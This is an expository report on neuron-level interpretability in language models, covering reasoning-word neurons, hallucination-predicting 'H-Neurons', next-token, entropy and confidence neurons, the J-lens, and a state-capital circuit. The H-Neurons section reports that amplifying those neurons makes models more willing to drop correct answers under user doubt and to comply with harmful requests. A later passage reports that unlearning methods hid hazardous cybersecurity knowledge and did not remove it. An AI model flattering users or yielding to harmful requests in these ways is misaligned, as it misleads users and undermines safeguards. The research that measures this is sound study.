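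These are word neurons by construction, so Rai and Yao tested whether the model's arithmetic depends on them. Adding random noise to these neurons' output vectors lowered accuracy from 16.83% to 4.54%, while doing the same to random neurons lowered it to 11.37%.

Part of that gap probably comes from how active the neurons were. A neuron multiplies its output vector by its activation, so it multiplies the noise too. The chosen neurons had an average activation of about 2.5 when they counted as active, compared with 1.15 for random neurons, so the same noise would have reached the residual stream at roughly twice the strength. Even if these neurons only affect word choice, a model that can no longer write "so" or "+" properly may also fail at a written solution. In Llama 3 8B, adding a little noise to 10 or 20 random neurons cut accuracy from 45.23% to under 2%, so the test is useless for that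 model.

Another of their experiments suggests that the neurons respond to the look of a worked solution. Rai and Yao used a prompt with eight solved examples and, in one version, replaced the calculated results with words such as "Dawson". Accuracy fell to 7.58%, but as the model read the prompt, the neurons were active almost as often as before (1,087 times, compared with 1,119) and just as strongly. They acknowledge that a model could "fake" this signal by writing a string of reasoning words.

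However, when Rai and Yao tried four general instructions, such as "Let's think step by step", the neurons' average activation rose with accuracy while the number of reasoning words in the output did not. This hints that the activation reflects more than vocabulary, but four instructions are a very small sample.

### Separating the reasoning from its words

The control that would decide the matter crosses the two properties:

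| | The text gives a cause | The text gives no cause |
|---|---|---|
| With "because" or "so" | The road was icy, so the car skidded. | The road was so long. |
| Without them | The icy road made the car skid. | The road was icy and the car was red. |

A neuron for causal relations should respond to both sentences on the left, while one for the words should respond to both in the top row. Researchers could then set the neuron to zero and ask the model questions about each sentence. If the model uses the neuron for causal reasoning, it should become worse at explaining why the car skidded, whichever wording it read, but still be able to name the car's colour. Neither of the 2024 studies ran this test.

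*For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) tests Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on sentences that end with a choice between "able" and "unable". In one example, someone studied hard, so they were able to pass. In another, someone breaks rules, so they were unable to join the team. Replacing "so" with "yet" reverses both answers. The design therefore separates a unit that responds to "so" from one that promotes "able". It can't separate a response to the word from a response to the relation, because "so" always marks a consequence in these sentences and "yet" always marks a contrast.

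The researchers swapped activations between paired sentences, one layer at a time. Swapping the output of some attention layers changed the answer, while swapping the output of MLP layers had little effect. A single MLP neuron is therefore unlikely to determine the answer in this task, though many MLP layers could each have effects too small for this test to detect.

The closest thing to the full control comes from a study of SAE features, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with features that were more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary web text. For the 100 strongest candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into the web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. The upper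 end of that range includes small effects, but in the main experiments the increase was large for 23% to 66% of the features.

The researchers looked more closely at 248 of the features that passed. For each feature, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the feature, and reworded real reasoning in ways meant to stop it from activating. None of the 248 met the researchers' criteria for a reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

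That standard is very strict, because the model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and needed only a few. A feature that usually followed reasoning could still fail. The result also may not hold for neurons. But it shows how easily a comparison between reasoning and ordinary text can pick out features that respond to vocabulary instead of reasoning, and both 2024 studies are open to a similar objection. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) starts from a better comparison, between successful and failed attempts at competition mathematics. Failed attempts are also full of "so" and "therefore", so a neuron that responds to those words is less likely to stand out.

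Larger groups of neurons have passed more demanding tests. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The researchers paired each item with one that differed in a single detail and had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's importance from the difference in its activation between the two items and the effect of that difference on the answer. A neuron that merely detects arithmetic has the same activation on both items, because they share almost all their words, so its estimated importance was zero.

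For each task, the researchers replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons with those from the twin, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Accuracy on other tasks in the same area fell by 25.9 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 points in other areas.

| Area the neurons came from | Loss on other tasks in that area | Loss in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
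| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Han and colleagues checked that similar wording in the prompts didn't explain the pattern. Similar answers might explain some of it, since many of the formal tasks end in a number and could share neurons that promote digits. Still, this is fairly strong evidence that large models use partly separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning. The evidence is about large groups of neurons, since 0.1% of the neurons in a model with 70 billion parameters is more than 2,000. None of the four areas is causal reasoning itself, though physical reasoning comes close.

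GPT-2 showed only the division between language and everything else. It also couldn't do the reasoning tasks, which is another reason to be cautious about claims of causal reasoning in GPT-2 XL.

### Neurons that predict false answers

A hallucination is a plausible answer that is false or has no support. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that are more active when a model gives one. Their method has four steps:

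1. Ask the model each question from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge collection, ten times. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers wrongly without admitting ignorance.
2. Have GPT-4o mark the tokens that contain the answer itself, leaving out phrases such as "The answer is".
3. Measure every neuron's contribution, averaged over the answer tokens and separately over the other tokens.
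4. Train a classifier with an L1 penalty to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-Neurons".

A neuron's contribution on a token is the length of the vector it adds, divided by the length of the MLP's whole output. The toy neuron from the start of this report, with an activation of −4.29, added (−0.86, 0.43), a vector of length 0.96. If the whole output had a length of 12, the neuron's contribution would be 0.08. A neuron with a high activation can still have a small contribution if its output vector is short. The measure ignores the activation's sign, so it doesn't separate positive activations from negative ones.

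The selected neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's total. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is about nine neurons out of 458,752. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the percentage of answers each classifier judged correctly, with selected neurons first and random neurons second. Guessing would score 50%.

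| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (web questions) | BioASQ (biomedical) | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
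| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The classifiers were trained only on TriviaQA, so their results on biomedical questions are encouraging. Results are less consistent in the last column, which uses questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Classifiers using the selected neurons did very well in four models but worse than chance in Llama 3.1 8B. Those using random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral 7B, so this test can also be easy. The only honest reply to such a question is "I don't know", and a classifier may be able to recognize that kind of reply without detecting falsehood.

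Classifiers trained on the chat models also worked on the corresponding base models. The signal therefore seems to arise when a model first learns to predict text, before it is trained to be helpful.

### Scaling the neurons

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise, adopted misleading information from the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request. All four rates generally rose with the factor. The average increase per unit of the factor was about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 9 and 7 points over the whole range. Some rates dipped along the way, and Gemma 3 4B became less likely to give in to a doubting user at high factors.

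The researchers conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result, in which the model supplies an answer because the user asked for one. They don't report scaling the same number of random neurons for comparison, so some of the change could be a general effect of disturbing the model. Their four tests also don't measure how often the models hallucinate on ordinary questions. They acknowledge that turning the neurons up or down isn't an effective way to control hallucination.

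### A replication with five checks

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of that model. They checked whether the selected neurons correlate with unselected ones, whether the selection is stable under resampling, whether a different penalty selects the same neurons, whether changing the selected neurons has more effect than changing random ones, and whether the same neurons are found with other datasets and models.

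The detection result replicated. Between four and nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B predicted whether an answer was false with a balanced accuracy of 71% on TriviaQA, 92% on BioASQ and 63% on NQ-Open. Gao and colleagues had reported 77%, 71% and 71% for the same model, though the two teams labelled answers differently.

Setting nine selected neurons to zero also had a small causal effect, lowering Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop is specific to the selected neurons.

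The direction of the effect is surprising, because switching off neurons that cause hallucinations should make a model more accurate. One possible explanation is that the scoring counted refusals as wrong, and a less compliant model might decline some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Cavus and colleagues don't report refusals separately, and they note that the intervention may have damaged the model's general abilities.

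The other checks gave evidence against the idea that these particular neurons are special. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. Some of this correlation may come from the contribution measure, which divides the values for all neurons in a layer by the same number. Resampling the training data also changed the selection. The overlap between two selections (the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one) averaged 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open.

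### Why an L1 penalty chooses arbitrarily

Suppose neurons A and B always make identical contributions, and the classifier predicts best when their weights add up to 2. It could divide that total in many ways:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All three classifiers make the same predictions and have the same L1 penalty, so nothing in the data favours A over B. In practice, two neurons are never quite identical, and a trivial difference determines which one the classifier uses. If B's contributions are always 10% larger than A's, a weight of 1.82 on B has the same effect as a weight of 2 on A. The L1 penalty is then lowest when all the weight is on B, even though both neurons carry the same information. If A happens to be slightly more predictive in the next sample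 of questions, the classifier may use A instead.

An L2 penalty is lowest when similar neurons share the weight, so it ranks neurons quite differently when many of them are correlated. When Cavus and colleagues switched to L2, only 1 of the 10 TriviaQA neurons stayed among the top 10. The count was 2 of 8 for BioASQ and 0 of 4 for NQ-Open.

A neuron can therefore carry information about hallucination and still get a weight of zero, often because the classifier already uses another neuron that carries the same information.

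### Predicting, affecting and locating

Predicting a behaviour, affecting it and being its only location are different claims, and each needs its own comparison.

Testing selected neurons on new questions can show that they predict hallucination, but showing that they predict it better than other neurons requires a comparison whose result doesn't depend on how many neurons are used. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, compared selected and random neurons on medical questions in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The selected neurons did better mainly in groups of fewer than about 50, and the advantage was gone by about 300. With 500 random neurons from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.859, almost the same as the best classifier's 0.863 (0.5 is chance). Gao and colleagues' random groups were often tiny, which helps explain why their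 selected neurons looked so exceptional.

Classifiers trained on these neurons also predict less well in a new field. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers in six fields and found an average score of 0.783 within a field but only 0.563 in a different one. Their fields included judging the tone of financial news and spotting insecure code, where a wrong answer is more a misjudgement than an invented fact. Transfer was better among the three question-answering datasets that Cavus and colleagues used, with scores from 0.63 to 0.87. The neurons can probably help detect false answers to factual questions in a new field, but they don't reliably detect other kinds of error.

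To show that neurons affect hallucination, researchers have to change them and compare the result with the same change to other neurons. The evidence from such tests is weak. When Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to zero in three models, the rate of wrong answers changed by about 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Vankadaru and colleagues found that steering with selected neurons worked no better than steering with random ones. The effect on compliance may be real, but compliance is a different behaviour from hallucination.

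H-Neurons would be a unique location only if repeated searches found the same neurons and no other group did as well. They fail both conditions. No neuron appeared in Gemma's selections for all three datasets, though the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four. The most persistent was neuron 4146 in layer 16, which also appeared in the medical model's selection for BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues suggest ablating it on its own but haven't yet done so. Because many neurons correlate with the selected ones, it may represent a larger group.

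## What a neuron's activation adds to the output

Gao and colleagues selected H-Neurons by the length of the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream. This length measures the size of a neuron's contribution, but not how it changes the model's prediction. Two neurons that add equally long vectors can make different words more likely, and some neurons add very long vectors without favouring any particular word. To find out what an activation does, researchers have to trace how its vector affects the model's prediction.

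### Direct and indirect effects

Later layers add to the residual stream without erasing it, so a neuron's vector is still part of the sum when the output matrix turns that sum into scores. This gives the neuron a direct effect. Leaving aside a rescaling step just before the output matrix, the neuron changes the score of token c by

activation × (w_out · u_c)

where w_out is the neuron's output vector and u_c is the output matrix's row for that token. Suppose the dot product is 0.5 for "an" and −0.1 for "a". At an activation of 4, the neuron raises the score of "an" by 2 and lowers that of "a" by 0.4. The lead of "an" grows by 2.4, which multiplies its odds against "a" by e^2.4, or about 11. Only differences between scores matter, so a neuron that raised every token's score by 2 would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

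The vector also has indirect effects, because every later layer takes the residual stream as its input. A neuron in layer 2 may have little direct effect on any token's score but activate neurons in layer 20 that change the scores more. The Qwen neurons that could stand in for a person's name probably work mostly this way, since the same output vector led to different answers depending on the question. Later layers can also cancel what a neuron added. Ablation measures the direct and indirect effects together, while vocabulary projection estimates only the direct one.

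### The "an" neuron

In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) studied a neuron whose effect on the output is largely direct. A model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces the word that determines which is correct. Miller and Neo gave GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) a prompt ending in "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", and it predicted "an" with a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", it predicted "a".

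They then ran the lemon prompt repeatedly, each time setting one neuron in layer 31 to its activation on the apple prompt. The lead of "an" over "a" differed between the two prompts, and changing neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of that difference. Changing the whole layer this way recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons made no net contribution.

This test covers only one pair of prompts, so Miller and Neo also ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. This happens because the dot product of the neuron's output vector with "an" is far higher than with almost any other token. The few exceptions are variants such as "An".

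A high activation is very good evidence that the model will predict "an". It is a poorer guide to whether "an" comes next in the text, because the model made "an" its top prediction only about 1,500 times, while the word occurred about 12,000 times. Miller and Neo suggest that smaller models may predict "a" instead because it is more common.

Other neurons that promote a word are less specific to it. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 has an unusually strong connection to "though", but its activation tracked predictions of "though" much less closely, because it also promotes "however". Miller and Neo then searched for neuron-token pairs in which the neuron was connected far more strongly to that token than to any other, and no other neuron was connected nearly as strongly to the token. In each of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation closely tracked predictions of its token. This strict search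 finds the clearest cases, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

Neo and colleagues later called these next-token neurons and found that the best matches are mostly in the last few layers. To find what activates these neurons, they took the dot product of each neuron's input vector with the output of each attention head (a unit that carries information between tokens). One head activated the "number" neuron for rankings, and another activated it for phone and passport numbers. A neuron for "as" had a head that was active in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as".

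The passages that activate the "number" neuron thus have different subjects and activate it through different heads, but the neuron promotes the same word each time. The descriptions of what the heads respond to are less reliable. GPT-4 wrote them and then used them to predict when each head would be active. Its predictions for heads in GPT-2 Large scored 0.575 on average, where 0.5 is chance.

### Comparing the input and output weights

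The input vector of the "an" neuron also matches the token "an", though less closely than its output vector does. The neuron seems to strengthen a prediction that earlier layers have already begun to make. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examined how common this is in 12 models with gated neurons. The paper used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

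The toy neuron from the start of this report had w_in = (0.5, −1) and w_out = (0.2, −0.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. When it processed x = (1, 2), a token related more to sport than to law, it added (−0.86, 0.43), which is less law and more sport, so it amplified what it had detected. If w_out had been (−0.2, 0.1), the neuron would have counteracted what it had detected.

Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons into six classes, with 0.5 as the cut-off for a clear similarity. For the gate, they ignore the sign.

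| Similarity of w_in and w_out | w_gate clearly similar to w_out | w_gate not clearly similar |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

The toy neuron is a conditional enrichment neuron, because its gate has a similarity of only 0.32 with w_out. When the gate is active, the neuron strengthens the w_in component of its input, whether that component is positive or negative.

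In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons belong to one of the first five classes, and up to 50% do in layers 7 to 11. More than four-fifths of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the typical similarity between w_in and w_out was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add information related to what they detect and that the later ones remove information the next prediction doesn't need, but they had not yet tested either idea by ablation. The pattern may also depend on the gate, since GPT-2 has no gates and its depletion neurons are mostly in earlier layers.

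The other 75% of neurons in the Llama model add a vector with no clear similarity to either input vector, so what activates them is a poor guide to what they add. The division isn't sharp, because many of these neurons still tend slightly towards enrichment, and almost no neuron adds exactly what it detects.

A neuron's effect on the output sometimes makes sense only when we also know what activates it. Neuron 10900 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B promotes "these" when its input vectors detect that the model is already likely to predict words like "today" or "nowadays". The connection is that "these" can begin the phrase "these days", which has a similar meaning. Gerstner and Schütze chose this neuron because they expected it to be interpretable, so it may not be typical.

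Judging a neuron's effect from its weights alone can also give the wrong answer. The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B has the weights of a depletion neuron, which should weaken "again" when the model is about to predict it. But when "again" is already likely, both of the neuron's input dot products are often negative, which gives a small positive activation, and the neuron then makes "again" more likely. Gerstner and Schütze found this effect with an early version of GLUScope. In their later paper on the tool, they report that this combination of signs made up 17% of the neuron's activations.

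### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons in the last layer have very long output vectors that barely favour any token over the others. This is surprising, because training penalises large weights and should shrink a vector that does nothing useful.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to neurons with long but unspecific output vectors. Raising their activations changed the entropy of the model's predictions unusually strongly, so the researchers named them entropy neurons. High entropy means that the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The study also compared neuron activations on 100 million tokens of text across five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. Between 1% and 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that counterparts in other models consistently activated on the same inputs. Training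 apparently arrives at these neurons from different starting points, so they are less likely to be accidents of one model.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains the mechanism, which depends on the rescaling step left out above. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before applying the output matrix. A neuron can therefore shrink every score by adding a long vector in a direction the output matrix ignores.

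For example, suppose the final vector has three entries. The first gives the score for "court", the second the score for "goal", and the output matrix gives the third zero weight. The model divides the vector by its length and multiplies the result by 5.

1. Without the neuron, the vector is (3, 4, 0), which has a length of 5. The scores are 3 and 4, and "goal" has a probability of 73%.
2. The neuron adds (0, 0, 12). The vector is now (3, 4, 12), which has a length of 13.
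3. The scores shrink to 1.15 and 1.54. "Goal" is still the top prediction, but its probability is only 59%.

The neuron has made the model less confident without favouring either word. Vocabulary projection would give it a score of zero for both.

To test this in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test while holding the size used in the rescaling step constant. This made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect, but no significant difference for 100 random neurons. The output matrix also maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero, as this mechanism requires, and the entropy neurons' output vectors lie almost entirely within those dimensions. The researchers found similar neurons in models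 of up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B.

The strongest example, neuron 2378 in layer 11, slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. After the fragment "Mes" in one text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss. The neuron is also active when text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. During the second copy, limiting the neuron's activation to its average from the first copy reduced entropy by up to 70%. The neuron's activation on repeated text seems to depend on attention heads that detect repetition, because disabling three of them brought the activation close to its level on the first copy.

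This neuron makes the model less certain of how repeated text will continue, though someone who read its top passages might reasonably call it a repetition neuron.

The same study found another group, token frequency neurons, that move the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each word. When neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M is more active, the predictions move closer to those frequencies, although its output vector promotes rare words. The researchers infer that the model normally predicts common words more often than their frequency warrants, so the neuron corrects an excess. This effect can't be determined from the output vector alone because it depends on what the rest of the model was already predicting.

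### Estimating indirect effects with the J-lens

Vocabulary projection works least well in earlier layers, where more of a neuron's effect is indirect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes later layers into account. They designed it to find concepts a model is ready to put into words, including ones that never appear in its output.

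A Jacobian is a table of rates. Here, it gives the change in each entry of the final residual stream for a small change in each entry at an earlier layer. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) sets out the calculation:

1. Run many prompts through the model. For each, compute the Jacobian from the residual stream at layer ℓ on one token to the final residual stream on the same token or a later one.
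2. Average these tables to get a single table, J_ℓ.
3. Multiply a vector from layer ℓ by J_ℓ and then by the output matrix, which gives a score for every token.

The average includes later tokens, so the scores can reflect words the model is likely to produce later as well as the next word. For a neuron, the vector in step 3 is its output vector, with the sign reversed when the activation is negative.

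The toy neuron added (−0.86, 0.43), where the first entry scored "court" and the second "goal". Vocabulary projection therefore predicts that it lowers "court" by 0.86 and raises "goal" by 0.43. Suppose that, on average, later layers halve any change in the first entry and add the same halved amount to the second. The neuron's final contribution is then (−0.43, 0), so the J-lens would show that it lowers "court" by 0.43 and has no effect on "goal".

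Averaging is also the method's main weakness. If a vector makes "goal" more likely in sports reports and less likely in business news, the two effects may cancel, and the reading describes neither. Some token positions also give very noisy rates. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, that sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each cluster and largely discards the clusters that produce poor readings. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did, which implies that some of the original's readings are wrong.

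*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, adds that the J-lens works mainly in terms of single tokens and is most informative in a limited range of layers. A contribution that no token expresses well, such as a change in confidence or a count of sentences, could be important even if the J-lens gives no clear result for it.

### Unrelated inputs and one output

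In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to reconsider three common objections to studying neurons: that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept can change from layer to layer, and that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They looked at what neurons add to the output as well as when they fire, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

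The "John" neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this approach is useful. The neuron looks polysemantic from its two prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about a Gospel, but it promotes "John" after both. Its automatic description leaves out "John", which is understandable because a neuron that helps predict a word has to be active before the word appears. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so projecting its output vector without reversing the sign would wrongly place "John" among the tokens it suppresses.

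Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still add unrelated concepts on different tokens. Neuron 9005 in Gemma, which ROTATE split into several directions, promotes "negative" at one pole and "until" at the other, but it can't do both on the same token. A neuron can also fire in many unrelated contexts without counting as one of these cases, as long as it adds something coherent each time. The result is compatible with the polysemantic neurons that Gurnee, Bricken and their colleagues found in 2023, because those studies mostly classified neurons by their inputs.

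The low rate is still a substantial finding. If superposition forced neurons to share their outputs as freely as their inputs, unrelated concepts should turn up together in output vectors much more often. But a low rate across a sample doesn't establish that any particular neuron is consistent, and the rate depends on what counts as unrelated. "Password" and "Gospel" seem unrelated, but someone could link them through "secret" or "word". The finding also depends on the quality of the J-lens reading. If the J-lens picks up only the clearest part of an output vector, it could miss a second, fainter concept.

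The "John" neuron raises a further problem, because the two Johns refer to different things, one of them a program. The neuron consistently contributes the same word. Whether this makes it monosemantic depends on whether "John" counts as a single concept or as a spelling that many concepts share.

To test the second objection, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another. If each layer represented concepts in its own way, a vector that promoted "John" from layer 28 should have a different effect when added at layer 15. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, even though the residual stream as a whole can change as each layer adds to it. This makes neurons from different layers easier to compare, though there may be exceptions.

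On the third objection, Shone and Dunlap agree with earlier researchers that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But when they traced facts through the model, they found that the neurons involved generally represented related concepts, and that the model reached the answer by several such paths. In a hypothetical example, a model is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel, and neurons for the Bible, for the apostles and for men's names each raise the score of "John" a little. Removing any one of them would still leave the others raising it.

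Spread-out facts could therefore still be readable, but a neuron can count as "related" to a fact without being specific to it. Neurons for the Bible and for men's names would also be active for many other facts, so they would show which subjects the model used without fully explaining why it produced "John" rather than "Luke". The redundancy may also matter for attempts to remove knowledge from models. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it instead.

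### When an output reading fails

The texts that activate a neuron can look mixed even when what it adds to the output looks consistent. Reading a neuron's effect from its output vector is most reliable when the neuron is in a late layer and the vector strongly favours a few related tokens. The "an" neuron fits this description well, and Miller and Neo confirmed its effect with both an intervention and a large collection of text.

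Reading a neuron's effect from the tokens its output vector favours fails for entropy neurons, which don't favour particular tokens. It can also mislead for token frequency neurons, whose effect depends on the predictions they are correcting. The method is less reliable when a neuron's effect passes through many later layers, because those layers may respond to the same vector differently in different contexts. An average across contexts can't reveal this, so researchers would need to switch the neuron off in several kinds of text and check whether the same tokens become less likely in each.

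Steering provides a partial check. *Neuron Lens* (October 2026) reports that its readings predict the effect of steering over 90% of the time. This result is more impressive if the predictions are specific, since guessing whether a word becomes more or less likely would be right about half the time. As with other steering experiments, the neuron may also contribute too little at its ordinary activation for the effect to matter.

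Even a correct output reading may be of little use for determining what a text is about. A strongly negative activation of the "John" neuron suggests that "John" is a likely next word, but an observer would have to read the prompt to find out whether it was about passwords or the Bible.

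## A Llama neuron that helps answer questions about state capitals

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues traced both steps through individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They were looking for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour.

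Earlier researchers had found the same two steps in Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Arora and colleagues tested whether they could use a model's own neurons instead.

### Scoring a neuron

The direct way to measure a neuron's importance is to change its activation and run the model again. Doing this for every neuron on every token would take far too many runs. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP to estimate all the effects together, with the same kind of score that Duan and colleagues had used for pronouns:

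score = activation × rate at which the answer's score changes with that activation

The "answer's score" is the sum of the scores of the five tokens the model ranks highest. If a neuron has an activation of −4, and the sum rises by 0.2 for every unit the activation falls, the neuron's score is −4 × −0.2 = 0.8. If the sum is 100, the neuron accounts for 0.8% of it. The researchers kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5%.

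The rate in this formula is a gradient, and an ordinary gradient can mislead because it describes only the effect of tiny changes. SiLU, for example, reaches its minimum of −0.28 at an input of −1.28. The gradient there is zero, so none of the output is attributed to the input. RelP instead treats SiLU as the input times a factor (0.218 here) and holds the factor fixed. This attributes the whole output to the input, since −1.28 × 0.218 = −0.28.

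RelP also treats as constants the attention weights, which set how much each token takes from earlier ones, and the number the model divides the residual stream by to rescale it. Gated neurons need one more correction because both of their dot products depend on x. If x grows by 1%, both products grow by 1% and the activation grows by about 2%. For the toy neuron with an activation of −4.29, the calculation would otherwise attribute about −8.6 to x, so RelP halves the result.

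Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared these estimates with the effects of swapping activations between prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. That test covered one task, naming the person who receives an object. Arora and colleagues found that RelP only tied with the best ordinary-gradient method on average on a broader benchmark for Llama 3.1, which scores whole attention heads and MLPs.

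Fixing these quantities also means that RelP misses some effects. Entropy neurons work mainly through the rescaling step, so RelP would give them scores near zero however much they changed the model's confidence. It would also miss a neuron's influence on which tokens the model attends to. And a neuron that raised all five top tokens equally would score well without favouring "Austin" over "Texas". A high score makes a neuron a good candidate, but an intervention is needed to show what the neuron does.

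### From Dallas to Austin

For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues read Choi and colleagues' descriptions of them, picked 23 neurons whose descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted those neurons into six groups: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three).

Some of these names are more specific than what the neurons respond to. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". If the question had been about Houston, the researchers might well have called the two "Dallas" neurons "Houston" neurons.

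To test each group of neurons, the researchers multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model answered with a different state's capital. This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, because a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not explain the switch to another capital.

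Arora and colleagues call it striking that the six groups match the categories from the earlier work on Claude. The match is weaker evidence than the steering, because they knew those categories when they picked 23 of the 257 neurons. The two methods may also have found some of the same parts. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. For all but one of the transcoders they tested, such copies made up at least 40% of the traced-circuit features in the last third of the layers. Each of these transcoders imitates a single layer, so the share could be different for cross-layer transcoders.

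### One neuron across 50 questions

Neuron 8079 in layer 23, at its negative pole, had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Its automatic description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". In a sentence such as "The capital of Texas is", that word comes just before the name of a capital. The prompts in this study end in "Answer:", so the neuron probably responds when the name of a capital should come next, whatever the preceding word. The description identifies a typical trigger but doesn't cover the neuron's effect.

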